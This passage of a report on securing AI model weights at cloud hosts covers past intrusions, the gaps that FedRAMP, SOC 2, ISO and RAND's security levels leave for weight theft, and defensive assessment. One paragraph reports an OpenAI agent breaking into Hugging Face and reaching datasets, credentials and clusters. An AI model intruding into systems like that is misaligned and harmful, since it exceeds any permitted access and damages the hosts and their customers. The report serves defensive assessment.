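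A host's management systems create machines, grant permissions and check identities. An intruder who controls them can appear to be an authorised user, so the ordinary access rules no longer help. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board described the clearest public example, an intrusion into Microsoft's hosted email service, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Chinese hackers had stolen a Microsoft cryptographic key, dating from 2016, used to sign proofs of identity for consumer accounts. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the board's finding that this key, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's checks, opened "essentially any Exchange Online account".

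The closest match in RAND's list of attack vectors is obtaining a secret on which an access system depends. RAND gives OC4 attackers only a 20–40% chance of success and OC5 attackers 40–60%, yet hackers had already stolen such a secret, a key, from Microsoft, one of the largest hosts. Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained it when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported. ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* says that a customer, the US State Department, noticed suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023.

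The hackers read email, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they reached model weights. Mailboxes have to accept logins from anywhere, whereas a host can keep weight storage off the public internet and require separate approval to read the weights. The same theft would threaten them only if their storage relied on the same identity system. An assessor can check this by asking which keys, if stolen, would let someone impersonate an authorised reader of the weights, and how old those keys are.

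Hosts can also depend on other hosts. Greig reports that in the second break-in at Fireworks AI, the intruder moved from the outside cloud provider to the company's own development machines and ran an unauthorised program there. A customer could have examined every safeguard that Fireworks itself operated and still missed this route. The assessment has to cover each provider in turn, down to whoever owns the machines.

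Physical access ranges from a technician opening a server to soldiers seizing a building. The large providers guard their data centres well by ordinary commercial standards, and RAND lists using such providers among its most basic protections. But it gives OC3 a 60–80% chance of getting a malicious portable device into an average company, and OC5 the same chance of success with an armed break-in. Breaking protective hardware is harder, at 20–40% for OC4. RAND also warns that organisations will find weights much harder to protect in countries where the local intelligence services are known to operate against domestic targets. If a host keeps copies of the same model in several countries, the risk can therefore differ between copies.

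### Stolen use and stolen data

Attacks on hosted AI are already common, but most of the known ones stole the use of a model rather than its weights. Help Net Security reports several such incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, on three continents. The criminals usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, and some ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

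These cases show how often cloud credentials are compromised, but they are not evidence that anyone reached the weights. Some intruders also explored further. One searched the victim's databases for administrator passwords and carried out storage operations that the investigators linked to data theft. Others created hidden accounts, including one disguised as a billing tool. A company that keeps its own fine-tuned weights in the same cloud account should worry more about this exploration than about the bill.

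Outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, but again not to its weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, they used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

The thieves who breached Mercor allegedly took about 4 TB of data, more than twice the size of Kimi K3's weights. If that figure is right, the size of the data did not stop them. Mercor was not guarding a leading model, and a host with a working cap on outgoing traffic should do better, but an assessor cannot assume that somebody will notice terabytes leaving.

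The July intrusion at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and several credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports the later findings that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking exercises, and that no other customer-facing models were affected. The agent was apparently not looking for model weights, so its access to several clusters is better evidence of the host's defences than the files it chose.

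### Confirmed thefts and undetected ones

Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. The closest case since then is the October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks, where intruders reached customers' models at a company whose business is hosting them. Press accounts do not establish that anyone copied a complete, finished model that its owner meant to keep secret, so on a strict definition there was still no publicly confirmed theft of that kind by early December 2026.

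Hearing of no thefts is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% estimate that somebody has stolen a leading developer's weights. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2% if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 16% if one in four do. Nobody knows the true proportion, but there are good reasons to think it is low for thefts by the most capable attackers.

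Stealing weights doesn't disrupt service or give customers any reason to complain, so the host has to detect the copying itself. In 2023 Microsoft learned of the email intrusion only after a customer spotted it. According to RAND, most state-backed groups remain in a victim's systems for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep it quiet, particularly if the news would alarm its customers or investors.

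If a criminal posted a leading model online or sold copies widely, researchers would probably recognise it within days, so the lack of any such case is fair evidence that public leaks of these models are rare. It provides very little evidence about theft by intelligence services, which would have good reason to run a stolen model privately.

Assessors therefore have to rely more on what attackers could do than on what they are known to have done. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter said that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. That rating leaves both companies open to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings apply to the developers, and a cloud host holding the same weights could be more or less secure.

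## How far established cloud security frameworks cover weight theft

Cloud providers usually try to show that they are secure with certificates and audit reports. These matter for frozen weights because the auditors have often examined the buildings, staff and networks involved in hosting the weights. But the underlying standards were written for ordinary business and government data, so an assessor has to work out which parts also guard against weight theft.

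### What each framework certifies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the American government's scheme for checking cloud services that federal agencies use. Its older route, Rev5, draws on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code, such as SC-7 in the system and communications protection family. SC-7(10) is an *enhancement*, an addition that makes SC-7 stricter. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* groups controls into three baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. FedRAMP starts from these baselines and adds more controls from the catalogue.

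In June 2026 FedRAMP reorganised its requirements as the Consolidated Rules for 2026. The old low, moderate and high levels became Classes B, C and D, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A new Class A is for providers working towards a higher class. The rules already apply to new certifications under FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, and will apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones from January 2027.

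To get a Rev5 certification in Class B, C or D, a provider must document how it meets every control on that class's list. It must also submit an assessment that a FedRAMP-recognised independent firm completed within the previous three months (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP expects these firms to describe what they examined and how, where a safeguard failed, and which risks matter to a potential customer. For Class A, a provider can instead qualify with a recent SOC 2 report and answers to a short list of FedRAMP's own rules, without a new assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised firm.

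Under 20x, providers show that they meet Key Security Indicators, such as restricting network traffic, and back each one with automated checks. Class C requires at least two checks per indicator and Class D at least four. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gave 31 August as the opening date for Classes B and C, and FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification in November. Class D is not yet open under 20x, though in October FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a pilot. For now, a host that wants Class D has to use Rev5, which will stop taking new certifications on 11 June 2027.

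SOC 2 is an audit report, not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and an accounting firm hired by the host examines the controls the host has chosen to meet them. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a host can add other subjects, including confidentiality. Two hosts with clean reports may protect their systems differently, because each picked its own controls.

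ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, including how an organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. An accredited certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks in between. An annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation must declare which of them apply in a Statement of Applicability and justify each omission. ISO 27017 gives further guidance for cloud services, including a few extra controls. It is a code of practice, so auditors usually check it as an addition to an ISO 27001 audit.

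Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, known as C5. As with SOC 2, an independent auditor reports on the design of the controls on one date or on their operation over a period. C5's criteria are more specific than SOC 2's, so the host has less freedom to choose its controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, whose fourth version contains 197 controls. A host can enter its own answers in the Alliance's public registry, STAR, or pay an outside auditor to check the controls alongside a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. An assessor using the registry should check which option the host chose, because self-reported answers may not have been checked by anyone outside the company.

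### Coverage of weight theft

The table shows what each framework requires on the subjects that matter most for weights. "Required" means the host must act on the subject. "Host defines" means the host must act but decides which information to cover, or how strictly. "Optional" means the framework includes the control but the basic certification does not require it. The letters after each FedRAMP control show which classes include it.

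| Subject | FedRAMP Rev5 | SOC 2 (2017 criteria) | ISO 27001:2022 and 27017:2015 | C5:2020 | Cloud Controls Matrix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight inventory | Host defines: CM-12 (C, D) | Host defines: CC6.1 | Required: A.5.9 | Required: AM-01 | Host defines: DSP-03 |
| Encryption when stored | Host defines: SC-28(1) (B, C, D) | Host defines: CC6.1 | Host defines: A.8.24 | Required: CRY-03 | Required: CEK-03 |
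| Encryption when in use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Operator access | Required: AC-6 (C, D). Optional: two-person approval, AC-3(2) | Required: CC6.3 | Required: A.8.2 | Required: IDM-06, IDM-07 | Required: IAM-10 |
| Tenant isolation | Required: SC-4 (C, D) | Host defines: CC6.1 | Optional: CLD.9.5.1 | Required: OPS-24 | Required: IVS-06 |
| Preventing exfiltration | Required: SC-7(10) (D). Host defines how often to test | Host defines: CC6.7 | Host defines: A.8.12 | Host defines: COS-01 | Host defines: DSP-17 |
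| Insiders | Required: PS-3 (B, C, D), IR-4(6) (D) | Host defines: CC1.4 | Required: A.6.1 | Required: HR-01 | Required: HRS-01 |
| Supply chain | Required: SR-3 (B, C, D) | Required: CC9.2 | Required: A.5.21 | Required: SSO-02 | Required: STA-08 |
| Physical access | Required: PE-3 (B, C, D) | Required: CC6.4 | Required: A.7.2 | Required: PS-04 | Required: DCS-09 |
| Notice of theft | Host defines: IR-6(3) (C, D) | Host defines: CC7.4 | Host defines: A.5.24 | Required: SIM-03 | Host defines: SEF-07 |

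Control numbers and contents change between editions, so an assessor should check which edition a report used. The ISO column also depends on the Statement of Applicability, because a host can leave out a "required" control if it gives a reason.

The frameworks overlap most on physical access and suppliers. An audit of a data centre's locks, visitor records and supplier reviews covers everything stored there, including model weights. Rules on who may use privileged accounts are nearly as common. In Classes C and D, FedRAMP requires hosts to give each person only the access their job needs and to log the use of privileged functions.

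None of the five frameworks requires hosts to encrypt weights while accelerators are using them. The nearest control in SP 800-53 is SC-39(1), which uses hardware to separate running programs, and FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* does not list it for any class. A host can pass all of these audits while the weights are unencrypted in accelerator memory.

Encryption in storage looks better covered, but the SP 800-53 control applies only to information that the organisation names, so a host could list customer records and leave out model files. Large providers are unlikely to make this omission because they generally encrypt everything they store. Letting the organisation define the scope matters more for controls on outgoing traffic and file location, because hosts do not restrict outgoing traffic or list the location of every file by default.

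FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* also omits two-person approval from every class, although SP 800-53 includes it as control AC-3(2), dual authorisation. C5 addresses the same risk through disclosure: under IDM-07, a host must tell a customer when its staff gain access to that customer's unencrypted data without prior consent. In the Cloud Controls Matrix, IAM-11 gives customers a part in approving the riskiest privileged roles. Both controls would help a developer that rents machines, but they are less certain to help in a managed model service, where the developer is more like a supplier than a customer.

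A "required" cell does not mean that the control would stop a capable attacker. All but one of the frameworks require background checks, but these find past misconduct and may miss an employee who took a bribe last month. NIST's baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, NIST's term for skilled attackers who stay in a system for a long time. Where either exists, NIST says, organisations will probably need more controls from its catalogue. Most of the attackers on RAND's list, which runs from criminal gangs and insiders up to the leading states, are ones that the baselines do not address.

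### One control in full: SC-7(10)

SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is the SP 800-53 control that comes closest to covering weight theft. It requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to "conduct exfiltration tests" at a frequency the organisation sets.

myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, a reference page on the control, reproduces NIST's guidance. The control covers accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. Suggested techniques include enforcing the expected format of network traffic, disconnecting outside connections except when someone needs them, and watching for infected machines that regularly signal to an outside server. NIST also suggests comparing traffic with the volume and type that the organisation expects. Checks on format and volume suit the predictable traffic of a server that runs a model.

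None of NIST's three baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, contains SC-7(10), the control for preventing exfiltration. FedRAMP adds it only in Class D. A Class C host must block network connections by default and allow them only as exceptions, under SC-7(5), and must analyse outgoing traffic for signs of hidden exfiltration, under SI-4(18). But the connection through which a model answers its users has to be one of those exceptions, and analysing traffic may reveal a theft without stopping it. A Class B host has only the basic boundary control, SC-7.

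The organisation sets one value, the frequency of the tests. FedRAMP sometimes sets such values itself, but it has not set this one. Under the Consolidated Rules, the provider must choose the frequency and record it in its *Security Decision Record*, which explains how the provider meets each requirement.

Other choices matter more to a developer, but the text has no blank for the files a test should use, the route the tester should try, the size of leak that counts as failure, or the attacker the host should be able to resist. One Class D host might run a yearly test in which an employee tries to email a spreadsheet of invented identity numbers to an outside address. Another might run a monthly test in which a tester with administrator permissions tries to send a file the size of a compressed model through the servers that answer requests. Both could satisfy the control, but only the second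 host would learn whether somebody could steal the weights.

The word "prevent" also sets an absolute standard that no host can guarantee to meet. An assessor will always have to judge the control by its tests, so a record of what the testers tried is more useful than a statement that the control is in place. In its agreement with the host, a developer can ask for better tests, which should include attempts to move both compressed and full-sized copies of the model.

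### Rating the impact of a stolen model

The class a host needs depends on an impact rating, which is assigned using the method in FIPS 199, a federal standard. The rater considers three kinds of failure separately: loss of *confidentiality* (unauthorised people see the information), loss of *integrity* (somebody alters it) and loss of *availability* (authorised users cannot get to it). Each is rated low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The system takes the highest of the three ratings, a rule that NIST calls the *high water mark*.

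For a leading developer's largest model, the confidentiality impact is high because a theft would be permanent, costly and possibly dangerous to the public. The integrity impact might be moderate because a doctored copy could mislead many users until the host noticed and reloaded the original. The availability impact might be low if other hosts serve the same model. The whole system takes the highest of these ratings (the "high water mark"), so it is high-impact and falls under NIST's high baseline or FedRAMP's Class D.

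Now suppose the rater looks only at what a federal agency puts into the same system, and the agency uses the model to draft notices that it will publish anyway. Disclosing the agency's prompts would do little harm, an undetected error in a notice could be serious, and a day without the service would be a nuisance. The rater would therefore rate the system moderate, or Class C.

| What the rater considers | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
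|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's largest model | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| The agency's prompts and draft notices | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| An insurer's small model, fine-tuned on claims files | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, and another rater could defend different ones. But the first two rows cover the same machines and model, and their results differ because one rating leaves out the weights. Stealing the weights would not reveal the agency's prompts, alter its notices or interrupt its service, so a rater who considers only the agency's data would record no harm.

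The classes differ on safeguards that matter for theft. A Class C host does not need SC-7(10), IR-4(6) (handling incidents caused by insiders), SI-4(20) (extra monitoring of privileged users), SR-9 (detecting tampering with equipment) or AC-4(4) (stopping encrypted traffic from slipping past the host's checks). AC-4(4) is relevant because a thief would probably encrypt the weights before sending them out.

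The method does not always lead to the strictest class. For the insurer's model discussed earlier, a moderate rating is reasonable because a theft would mainly put the claimants' records at risk. The claims files would probably get the same rating, and in that case leaving out the weights would change nothing.

The omission comes from FedRAMP's narrower purpose, which is to protect the government's data, rather than from NIST's procedure. Under that procedure, organisations should consider all the information that a system processes, stores or transmits, and count harm to other organisations and to the nation, so weights easily qualify.

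### What falls outside the certificate

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment every part of a service likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A server that answers an agency's questions is in scope because it handles the agency's prompts. The file that server loads its weights from is probably in scope too, since tampering with it would change the answers.

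A security certificate may cover some copies of a model's weights but not others. Suppose a host runs 40 copies of a model for federal agencies and a thousand for commercial customers in other regions, and also keeps a backup and a version awaiting release. The assessment could properly cover only the 40 federal copies and the systems that support them. Since a thief could use any copy, the first step is to compare the certificate's scope with a list of where the weights are.

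FedRAMP also excludes software that an agency installs on its own systems and the provider does not help operate. A model that an agency installs and runs itself could fall under this exclusion. Its protection would then depend on the agency's own security approval.

The other frameworks let the host choose what is assessed. A SOC 2 report covers the system that the host describes, and an ISO 27001 certificate covers the part of the organisation that it names. A certificate for a company's storage service may not cover its newer service that runs AI models, even though the certificate carries the company's name.

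Hosts often rely on controls that another company operates, which NIST calls *inherited* or common controls. For example, a company that runs its model service in another provider's audited data centre does not need to inspect the fences again. NIST still expects the company to decide whether such a control gives enough protection for its own purposes. The fences may be adequate, but the data centre's owner will not know which of the tenant's files are weights or who should be able to read them.

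Some controls go unimplemented because one company assumes the other has handled them. Mendix's *SC-07 (10) System and Communications Protection*, a page for users of its software-building platform, makes the customer responsible for setting the requirements and implementing safeguards against exfiltration. The page uses an older wording of the control, but this division is common. If the customer assumes that the platform's certificate covers exfiltration, neither company will implement the safeguards. In a managed model service, the host would have to take full responsibility for the control, since the developer has no access to the account that holds the weights.

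FedRAMP has made such dependencies easier to see. Since November 2026, its public marketplace has listed the outside services within each certified product's scope and whether those services are themselves certified. Providers have to document an outside service only if it could affect federal customer data, so a supplier that handles only weights might not appear.

FedRAMP's incident-reporting duty has the same limit. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers must report an incident to FedRAMP and the affected agencies if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Deadlines are as short as 15 minutes for serious incidents in Class D. The duty would probably not apply if a thief took only the weights. Under control IR-6(3) of SP 800-53, an organisation shares information about an incident with the suppliers involved. The host could treat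 the developer as a supplier of its model service and warn it under this control, which sets no 15-minute deadline.

FedRAMP's treatment of AI services follows the same pattern. In August 2025 it began to prioritize conversational AI products that federal workers would use routinely. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said that its faster process cut approval time from months to a few weeks. FedRAMP (2025) lists five criteria, most of which concern demand, purchasing arrangements, business features and readiness for approval. The data criterion requires the provider to keep customers' data separate, and to keep any model information derived from training on a customer's data inside that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.

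This last requirement protects weights only if they contain the customer's information, as a model fine-tuned on an agency's own files would. The criteria do not mention the developer's original model, from which every customer's version starts. This omission does not show that the government thinks those weights unimportant, because the criteria determine which products go first in the queue, and the products still have to meet FedRAMP's ordinary security requirements. But an assessor should not treat priority status as evidence that anyone has checked how well the developer's model is protected against theft.

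### Whether general controls are enough

A cloud provider can reasonably argue that weights are one more kind of confidential data and that its existing controls already protect them. Most routes to the weights begin as ordinary intrusions, through a stolen password or an account with too many permissions. A host that limits account permissions, fixes flaws quickly and monitors its network will stop many of these attempts, whatever file the intruder wants. SP 800-53 also refers to "information" in general, so it allows a host to apply every control to weights.

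The case for relying on general cloud security frameworks is strongest for small models of modest value and for developers that rent machines, because there the weights are simply a customer's data. It is weaker where weights differ from other data. Hosts would need to encrypt them in use, limit the total volume leaving the network, keep track of thousands of identical copies, and defend against insiders and states. The general frameworks either omit these measures or let the host decide how far to take them. Control sets written for AI systems try to fill some of the gaps.

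Certification does give some evidence about how safe weights are with a host. A FedRAMP Class D certification means that an independent firm has examined the host's physical security, staff checks, logging, supplier reviews and protection against exfiltration. FedRAMP also requires penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, for Classes B to D. Classes C and D also require broader exercises that imitate a real attacker. A host without any of these controls and tests would be a much worse place for weights. Nobody has published evidence on whether certified hosts lose fewer models, but it would be hard to collect because no theft of a secret, finished model has been publicly confirmed.

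Both arguments depend on whether the host counted the weights when it set the scope and chose the details the frameworks leave open. The host's Security Decision Record, ISO Statement of Applicability and SOC 2 system description should already show this. If they include the weights, and the tests used files like the weights, much of the general framework applies. If the weights are missing, the certificate supports conclusions only about the surrounding buildings, staff and systems.

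The depth of testing can also vary. FedRAMP piloted 20x at the moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026, and AI services with priority status were among those eligible. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in the pilot were unsure how deep their testing should go and how much it should cover. FedRAMP has since issued its full rules, but the finding is still a reason to ask for the test records of an early 20x certification, particularly where the host relies on it for a new AI service.

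Assessments also go out of date, so the customer has to keep checking. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four federal agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. The State Department did not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for one system. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave no evidence of collecting or reviewing audit logs for either of its two systems, and the Small Business Administration had done neither for one of its systems.

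GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, and GAO examined how agencies protect their own data, not how hosts protect weights. Its findings are still relevant to assurance because certification relies on customers reading what the provider sends them afterwards. Under the Consolidated Rules, providers must issue quarterly reports covering, among other things, reported incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. If a developer has access to these reports and its staff read them, it could learn that its host had accepted a weakness in the system that stores its weights.

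## Control sets written for AI systems and for model weights

A host can pass a general cloud audit without listing model weights among the assets it protects, so several organisations have published controls that name AI models. Most of these cover risks to AI systems in general, from tampered training data to hidden instructions in a prompt, and treat weight theft as one item among many. RAND and a non-profit that builds on its work have written stricter controls aimed mainly at theft.

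### General controls for AI systems

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association behind the Cloud Controls Matrix, extended that matrix to AI in 2025. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix came out in July 2026 and has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, by Alliance analyst Bregkou (2026), explains that the AI matrix contains the whole cloud matrix, so a host that already follows the cloud version can add the AI controls without starting again.

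The main addition is Model Security, a domain with 13 controls. According to Bregkou, it covers poisoned or manipulated models, prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input), unauthorised access to models, protection of weights, and the security of the systems that run a model. Some of the controls therefore have little to do with weight theft. For example, MDS-13 covers how programs save a model to a file, because some file formats can carry hostile code.

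The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides duties among five roles. A model provider develops and distributes the model. An orchestrated service provider runs a platform through which organisations use models, an application provider builds products on them, and an AI customer uses the result. A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure and must put in place controls "to mitigate security, privacy, and compliance risks in the cloud services they provide". This duty covers weights without mentioning them, so how well they are protected depends on the individual controls and how the host carries them out.

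A host's role depends on the hosting arrangement. If a developer rents machines and runs its own model there, the host is only a cloud service provider. In a managed model service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the host is also an orchestrated service provider, because it runs the platform. An assessor should check which roles a host claimed before reading its answers, since a host that answered only as a cloud service provider might leave out the software that loads the weights.

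A host answers a questionnaire of 320 questions. As with the cloud matrix, it can publish its own answers (STAR for AI Level 1) or pay for an outside audit (Level 2). Neither level specifies how capable an attacker the host should be able to stop.

An assessor should not treat compliance with a general AI governance framework as evidence that weights are safe. By Bregkou's count, 110 of the matrix's 247 objectives have no counterpart in NIST's AI risk frameworks, and 85 have none in the EU AI Act. Both leave the security of data centres and encryption keys largely to other rules.

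Even a control that mentions model weights can be easy to meet. A 2026 RAND guide to AI security includes a table of controls for weights. One is "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only," and another is to base access on people's roles and privileges. A host with encrypted disks and a short access list could satisfy both, but an authorised employee could still copy the weights.

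NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through *overlays*, which are published adjustments that add, remove or tighten controls for a particular use. An overlay can also fill in values that a control leaves open, as FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* does for federal cloud services. NIST published the concept for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) in August 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists model weights among the components that the overlays will address.

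Progress has been slow. NIST (2026) planned a volume on method and four overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It aimed to issue the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In late October, the newest document on the project's page was a January outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns or score job applicants. Large language models are to be covered in a later volume, and none of the planned volumes is specifically for hosting providers.

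Two parts of the outline are useful to an assessor. It adds SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration that NIST's own baselines omit, and it applies AC-6, which limits permissions, to the accounts that programs use. Organisations should consider restricting each of these accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. That would have prevented the flaw Unit 42 found on Vertex AI, where one model's account could read every other model's storage.

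The guidance on SC-7(10) is less helpful for weight theft because it deals mainly with people who extract information about a model or its training data by querying it. Its suggested tests check for that kind of extraction. The outline also assumes a moderate-impact system, whereas the theft of a leading developer's model would have a high impact. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and released a preliminary draft for comment ahead of a workshop in January 2026. The framework lists outcomes, such as knowing which assets an organisation has, and lets each organisation choose its safeguards. An assessor could use the profile to check that a host has considered its AI systems, but would need SP 800-53 or a similar catalogue to check particular safeguards.

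MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, published the SAFE-AI framework in 2025. It links known methods of attacking AI systems, drawn from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, to controls in SP 800-53. An assessor can start with a threat, such as model theft, and find the relevant controls. SAFE-AI helps assessors choose what to examine, but the strength of each control still depends on SP 800-53 and on the values the host sets.

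### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers in the matching class of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. For each level it gives a *benchmark*, a list of measures that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum.

RAND says it chose fixed levels because frameworks such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework let organisations set their own requirements, so two companies can define adequate security very differently. That may be acceptable when a company bears its own losses, but a stolen AI model could endanger other people. RAND also acknowledges that a company may follow a fixed list and neglect risks specific to its own systems.

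The levels are cumulative from SL1 to SL4, and the table shows the main measures that each benchmark adds.

| Level | Attackers it should probably withstand | Main additions to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | A cloud provider's data centres, multifactor login, access logs, encryption of weights on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, encrypted transfer, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
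| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Central storage on dedicated devices, interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing where available, hardware protection for logs |
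| SL5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations (OC5) | Advanced network isolation, with some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL2, RAND's main concern is thoroughness, since one neglected email system can undo careful work elsewhere. SL2 also introduces monitoring of weight copies, and RAND stresses keeping all copies on a small number of controlled systems because many later safeguards depend on it.

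SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A host at SL2 might keep out most opportunistic hackers, but any of several storage administrators could still take the weights. SL3 is therefore the lowest level that covers the host's own staff.

At SL3, RAND assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's account or an unknown software flaw, and limits how much that advantage helps. Authorised people work with the weights only through software that limits copying, so an engineer might run a test on the model without being able to open the file. As little code as possible may handle the weights, and two independent layers of security should prevent a single failure from exposing them.

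Under the SL3 benchmark, suppliers should also be as secure as the organisation itself. RAND extends this principle to air-conditioning suppliers. A cloud provider is one of the developer's most important suppliers, so a developer could not reasonably consider itself at SL3 while running its weights on an SL2 host.

SL4 moves some protections from software into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot easily switch them off. It also covers methods of information theft that ordinary criminals seldom use. The storage system must resist the simplest TEMPEST attacks, in which a spy picks up signals that electronic equipment gives off. People may not bring devices near the system, and source-code auditors must examine the hardware used on devices.

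RAND did not expect companies to climb the levels one step at a time in every respect. In announcing the study, RAND (2024) urged leading developers to begin with seven measures:

- keep all weights on a few monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with access;
- harden the interfaces against copying;
- hire outsiders to attack the systems as a test;
- build several layers of defence;
- set up insider threat programmes;
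- adopt confidential computing.

RAND said that companies had not widely adopted any of these measures but could implement all of them within a year. The list includes confidential computing, which appears in the benchmarks only at SL4. A host should therefore not delay a useful measure just because it belongs to a higher level.

### RAND's 2026 control set for SL3

The SL3 benchmark from 2024 is a list of short labels, such as "insider threat program", with further explanation in an appendix. Two assessors could disagree about whether a host had met it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is closer to an auditor's checklist. It contains 262 controls that RAND adapted from SP 800-53, and organisations can phase them in over six to twelve months.

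The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. The 2024 study gave these attackers more than a 60% chance of success on only 13 vectors, so the new set either also covers less likely routes or reflects a higher estimate of what criminals and insiders can do.

A host that already has a FedRAMP certification can reuse some of its evidence for a control set built on SP 800-53. The number of controls in a set is a poor guide to its strictness. NIST's high baseline has 370 controls, more than RAND's set, but it omits some of the few that matter most for weights, such as two-person approval.

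The 2024 benchmark shows where SL3 is more demanding than Class D, FedRAMP's strictest class. The last two columns of the table below show how the work is divided under each hosting arrangement.

| SL3 measure | Nearest requirement in FedRAMP Class D | Who acts if the developer rents machines | Who acts in a managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage of weights on dedicated devices | A record of where information is (CM-12), if the host includes weights | Developer, on machines that the host sets aside | Host |
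| Interfaces that hinder copying | No specific equivalent | Developer | Host |
| Approval by several people | None, since AC-3(2) is optional | Each company for its own staff | Host |
| Regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | Control of physical access (PE-3) | Host | Host |
| Insider threat programme | Staff screening (PS-3) and handling of insider incidents (IR-4(6)) | Each company | Host |
| Expert attack tests that include insiders and the weights | Exercises that imitate a real attacker | Both companies together | Host |

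If a developer rents machines, neither it nor the host can reach SL3 alone. Even if the developer builds an excellent interface for its engineers, a host administrator who can read the underlying storage can still copy the weights. The host does not control how many of the developer's engineers can open the weights, however closely it watches its own administrators. Each company should know which controls the other has taken on, and somebody should test the two sets together.

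In a managed service, the host does nearly all the work. A host serving several developers can spread the cost of the controls across them. But the same staff and systems may then protect every developer's weights, so a single failure could expose several companies' models.

The timetable of six to twelve months is RAND's estimate. A large cloud provider may already have most of the ordinary controls, but its storage and login systems serve many other customers and are hard to change. A smaller host's systems may be easier to change, but it may have more controls to add. Frozen weights are vulnerable from the day they arrive, so a host that accepts a model at the start of a year-long programme leaves it exposed during the work. An assessor should credit only controls that already operate and list the rest as residual risk.

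The order in which a host does this work affects how much risk remains while it is under way. A host that first gathers its scattered copies of the weights into a few known places can apply the other controls there. If it starts with better staff training or more monitoring tools, it may leave a forgotten backup unprotected for most of the year.

### The draft standard for SL5

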